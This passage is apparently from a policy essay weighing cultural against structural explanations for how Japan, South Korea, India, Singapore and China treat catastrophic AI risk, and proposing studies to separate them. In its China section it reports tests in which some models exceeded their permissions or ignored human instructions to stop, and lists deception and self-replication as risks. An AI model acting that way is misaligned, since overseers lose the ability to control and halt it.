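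Koskinen estimates that independent Japanese organisations need another $2.1 million for 2027. This is less than 4% of the extra money that Japan's AI safety institute received in the fiscal 2025 budget, but the institute makes no grants. Other public money for safety research goes through programmes designed for companies and consortia. Koskinen runs one of the organisations that would benefit, so the estimate deserves some caution. The failed applications are better evidence of need, and the 80 events suggest that people are interested even when nobody pays them.

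The shortage of independent organisations is not new. In a talk in Japan, Takahashi (2024) said that long-term AI risks had received relatively little attention there and that few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. He contrasted this with the United States, Britain and Canada, where AI safety organisations were multiplying and many were independent non-profits.

Ajay doubts that money is the main problem and thinks new money will change little until Japan chooses a research speciality, as Singapore did with methods for verifying AI systems. This is still a structural explanation, because a government can choose a speciality without changing its people's beliefs.

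### Language, ministries and a sense of powerlessness

Koskinen says that many Japanese decision-makers want to learn about AI risk but lack material in Japanese. This obstacle hardly applies in Singapore or India, and it may be weakening in Japan. Ajay describes how a major newspaper covered the Hugging Face attack in technical detail on its front page the next day.

In all four countries, the bodies that write most AI guidance are also responsible for promoting the digital industry. Japan's priorities are fairly clear from a draft outline of its AI Basic Plan, which puts governance third among four policy areas, after using AI and developing it. Officials who are judged by how widely AI is adopted have good reason to present safety as a way to make customers trust AI enough to buy it.

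If mandates matter, bodies with different jobs in the same country should write about AI risk differently. Two examples suggest that they do. South Korea's science ministry did not discuss catastrophe in its ethics standards, while researchers affiliated with the intelligence service proposed testing what models can do in cyberattacks. India's central bank, which is responsible for financial stability, called AI a new kind of operational risk. Culture cannot easily explain differences between offices in the same country, but two examples are very few, and the Korean standards are several years older than the testing proposal.

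Finally, people may believe that a country without frontier models cannot affect extinction risk. Suppose an official in Washington and one in Tokyo both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. With a year's work, the Washington official could lower it to 4.9%, but the Tokyo official could lower it only to 4.999%, a reduction one hundredth as large. The Tokyo official could be just as worried about catastrophe and still sensibly spend the year reducing bias in hiring tools.

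There is little direct evidence for this belief. It resembles the arguments that speakers in Seoul made against slowing down alone, but they were talking more about a technology gap than about extinction. The belief can also be self-fulfilling, since a government that expects to have no influence will not pay for the testers and diplomats who might give it some. It is probably too pessimistic for South Korea, given its place in the chip supply chain.

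### What each explanation predicts

If lasting beliefs cause the pattern, it should change slowly and look similar in culturally close countries. If money, mandates and access cause it, it should change within a few years of changes in them, and countries in similar positions should resemble one another. The table also gives the evidence up to December 2026.

| | Cultural prediction | Structural prediction | Evidence so far |
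|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Decades | Months or years | Japan drafted penalties 18 months after passing a law without any |
| Which countries are alike | Those with similar traditions | Those with a similar place in the AI industry | Mixed |
| After new funding | Same topics, more work | More work on severe risks | Japan's institute now plans weapons tests |
| Bodies within one country | Mostly alike | Different if their mandates differ | Two examples of difference |
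| Researchers who move abroad | Keep their views | Adopt the concerns of their new workplace | No good data |

Japan and South Korea show why the second row is mixed. They share Buddhist and Confucian traditions, and both trail the leading American developers. Yet South Korea's institute tests every model in the national foundation model programme for performance and safety every six months, according to its representative, quoted by Ajay. Koskinen found no published evaluation of a frontier model by Japan's institute. Culture does not predict this difference, and neither does a structural account based only on who has frontier models. A more detailed structural account does better, because South Korea's state-backed models give its institute something to test.

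### China as a test case

China is a better test because it shares many traditions with Japan and South Korea but also has frontier developers. If East Asian culture kept people from thinking about loss of control, Chinese experts should say little about it.

In November 2025, an expert programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. It describes official Chinese documents as offering guidelines for "trustworthy AI to address the risks of technological loss of control". This phrase combines the responsible AI and catastrophic risk framings, with trustworthiness as the goal and loss of control as one of the dangers.

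The programme went further a year later in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). One of its five categories is "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", which includes deception, self-replication and loss of control. The paper states that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that superintelligence would remain controllable. It calls on developers to be cautious in related research and deployment until they have established adequate safety. It also cites tests by a Beijing institute in which some models exceeded their permissions or did not obey human instructions to stop.

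Yet the writers consider misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing concerns, because these already cause harm. For catastrophic risk, they rely mainly on capability tests and expert judgement. The four countries' guidance has a similar ordering, but the Chinese programme discusses the extreme case at much greater length.

The text is not government policy. The writers say it represents no institution or country, and Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the programme with Zeng Yi of Renmin University. Still, the contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and state-owned telecommunications companies. In September 2026, a Chinese national standards committee also addressed the subject when it published version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which has a separate scheme for managing the risks of AI agents.

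The strong claim that East Asian traditions prevent serious discussion of loss of control is therefore false, because such discussion takes place in China. Frontier developers are not necessarily the reason for it, however. The Chinese government has long sought to control information, which gives it a political motive to worry about technology that escapes control. It also competes with the United States and may want to appear the more responsible power.

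Some Western countries do not fit the structural account well. Finland and Norway have no leading developers, but they led the September 2026 declaration on controlling frontier AI. The United States has most of the leading developers, and its president calls warnings about AI safety a hoax. A frontier industry seems to give a country experts who understand the danger, but its government may still reject their warnings.

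The Philippines is harder to classify because it could fit the religious, linguistic and institutional explanations. Ajay reports that a legislative researcher there introduced the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record. The country has no frontier developers, but it is mostly Christian, uses English widely and has an active AI safety group that had trained the researcher.

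### Japan's turn towards binding rules

Japan allows the two explanations to be compared over time. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Cabinet Office working group cited new dangers, uncooperative companies, and existing laws in California and the European Union as reasons for the draft law. These are all events or institutional problems. Japanese religion and attitudes to robots are unlikely to have changed much in the 18 months since parliament passed the AI Promotion Act.

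Three members of the working group had worked on the ruling party's 2024 draft, so they had not needed to change their minds. Their idea returned to the agenda when circumstances made it easier to defend, as the structural account predicts.

Supporters of a cultural explanation can reasonably reply that events determine when officials notice a risk, while culture shapes how they describe it. Much of the Japanese government's language has stayed the same. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for a move from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust" in a heading of its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). On 5 December, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the government planned to review more than 16,000 laws and rules so that people could use AI more widely.

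This continuity has a structural explanation too. The officials who want penalties for companies still have to promote AI, so they have a reason to keep describing safety as a matter of trust. The vocabulary isn't specifically Japanese either. The European Union's AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and the Chinese writers use similar words.

No evidence could count against the cultural explanation if silence about loss of control, a law against it and the wording of that law can all count as Japanese culture. Its supporters would have to say in advance what is distinctive about a Japanese description of loss of control. One candidate is coexistence between humans and AI, an idea Yamakawa uses often. But according to published accounts, the draft law sets out duties, reports and orders, much as an American or European law would.

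### Data that could separate the two accounts

Researchers who change countries would provide the most direct evidence. A survey could ask AI researchers from Japan, South Korea and India how likely they think loss of control is and how much of their work concerns it, both before they move to a developer in London or San Francisco and two years after. Comparing emigrants with people who stayed would be less reliable, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to leave. The survey should also follow foreigners who move to Tokyo. If they stop working on severe risks without becoming less worried, jobs and funding would explain the change better than belief.

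A funder could test the structural explanation by running a lottery. Suppose 60 qualified people in Japan apply for AI research salaries and the funder has money for 30. It could choose the 30 at random, let them pick their own topics within AI safety, and compare the two groups two years later. If the structural explanation is right, many more people in the funded group than in the unfunded group would be working on severe risks. If the funded researchers mostly chose fairness and reliability, a shortage of money would not explain the pattern.

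Yamakawa's claim about concrete and abstract argument needs an experimental test. Officials in Tokyo and London could each receive one of two briefings in their own language. Both briefings would contain the same evidence, but one would start with a probability of catastrophe and the other with an AI agent that broke into a company. If the concrete version worked better by the same amount in both cities, officials' preference for concrete argument would be real but would not explain why Japan differs from Britain.

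Government documents could show whether both accounts are partly right. Suppose the share of official AI documents that discuss loss of control rose from 10% to 40% in Japan between 2025 and 2026, and from 30% to 60% in Finland. The rise of 30 percentage points in each country would suggest that both governments were reacting to the same events. The 20-point gap between the countries in both years would need another explanation, possibly culture or a lasting difference between institutions.

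Researchers could then compare only documents from bodies with the same mandate, such as cybersecurity agencies. If the gap shrank from 20 points to five, differences in who writes the documents would account for most of the original gap. Culture might still have influenced which ministry got the job. To check, researchers would have to look at how each government chose the ministry, including which ministries asked for the work and which already had the staff and budget to do it.
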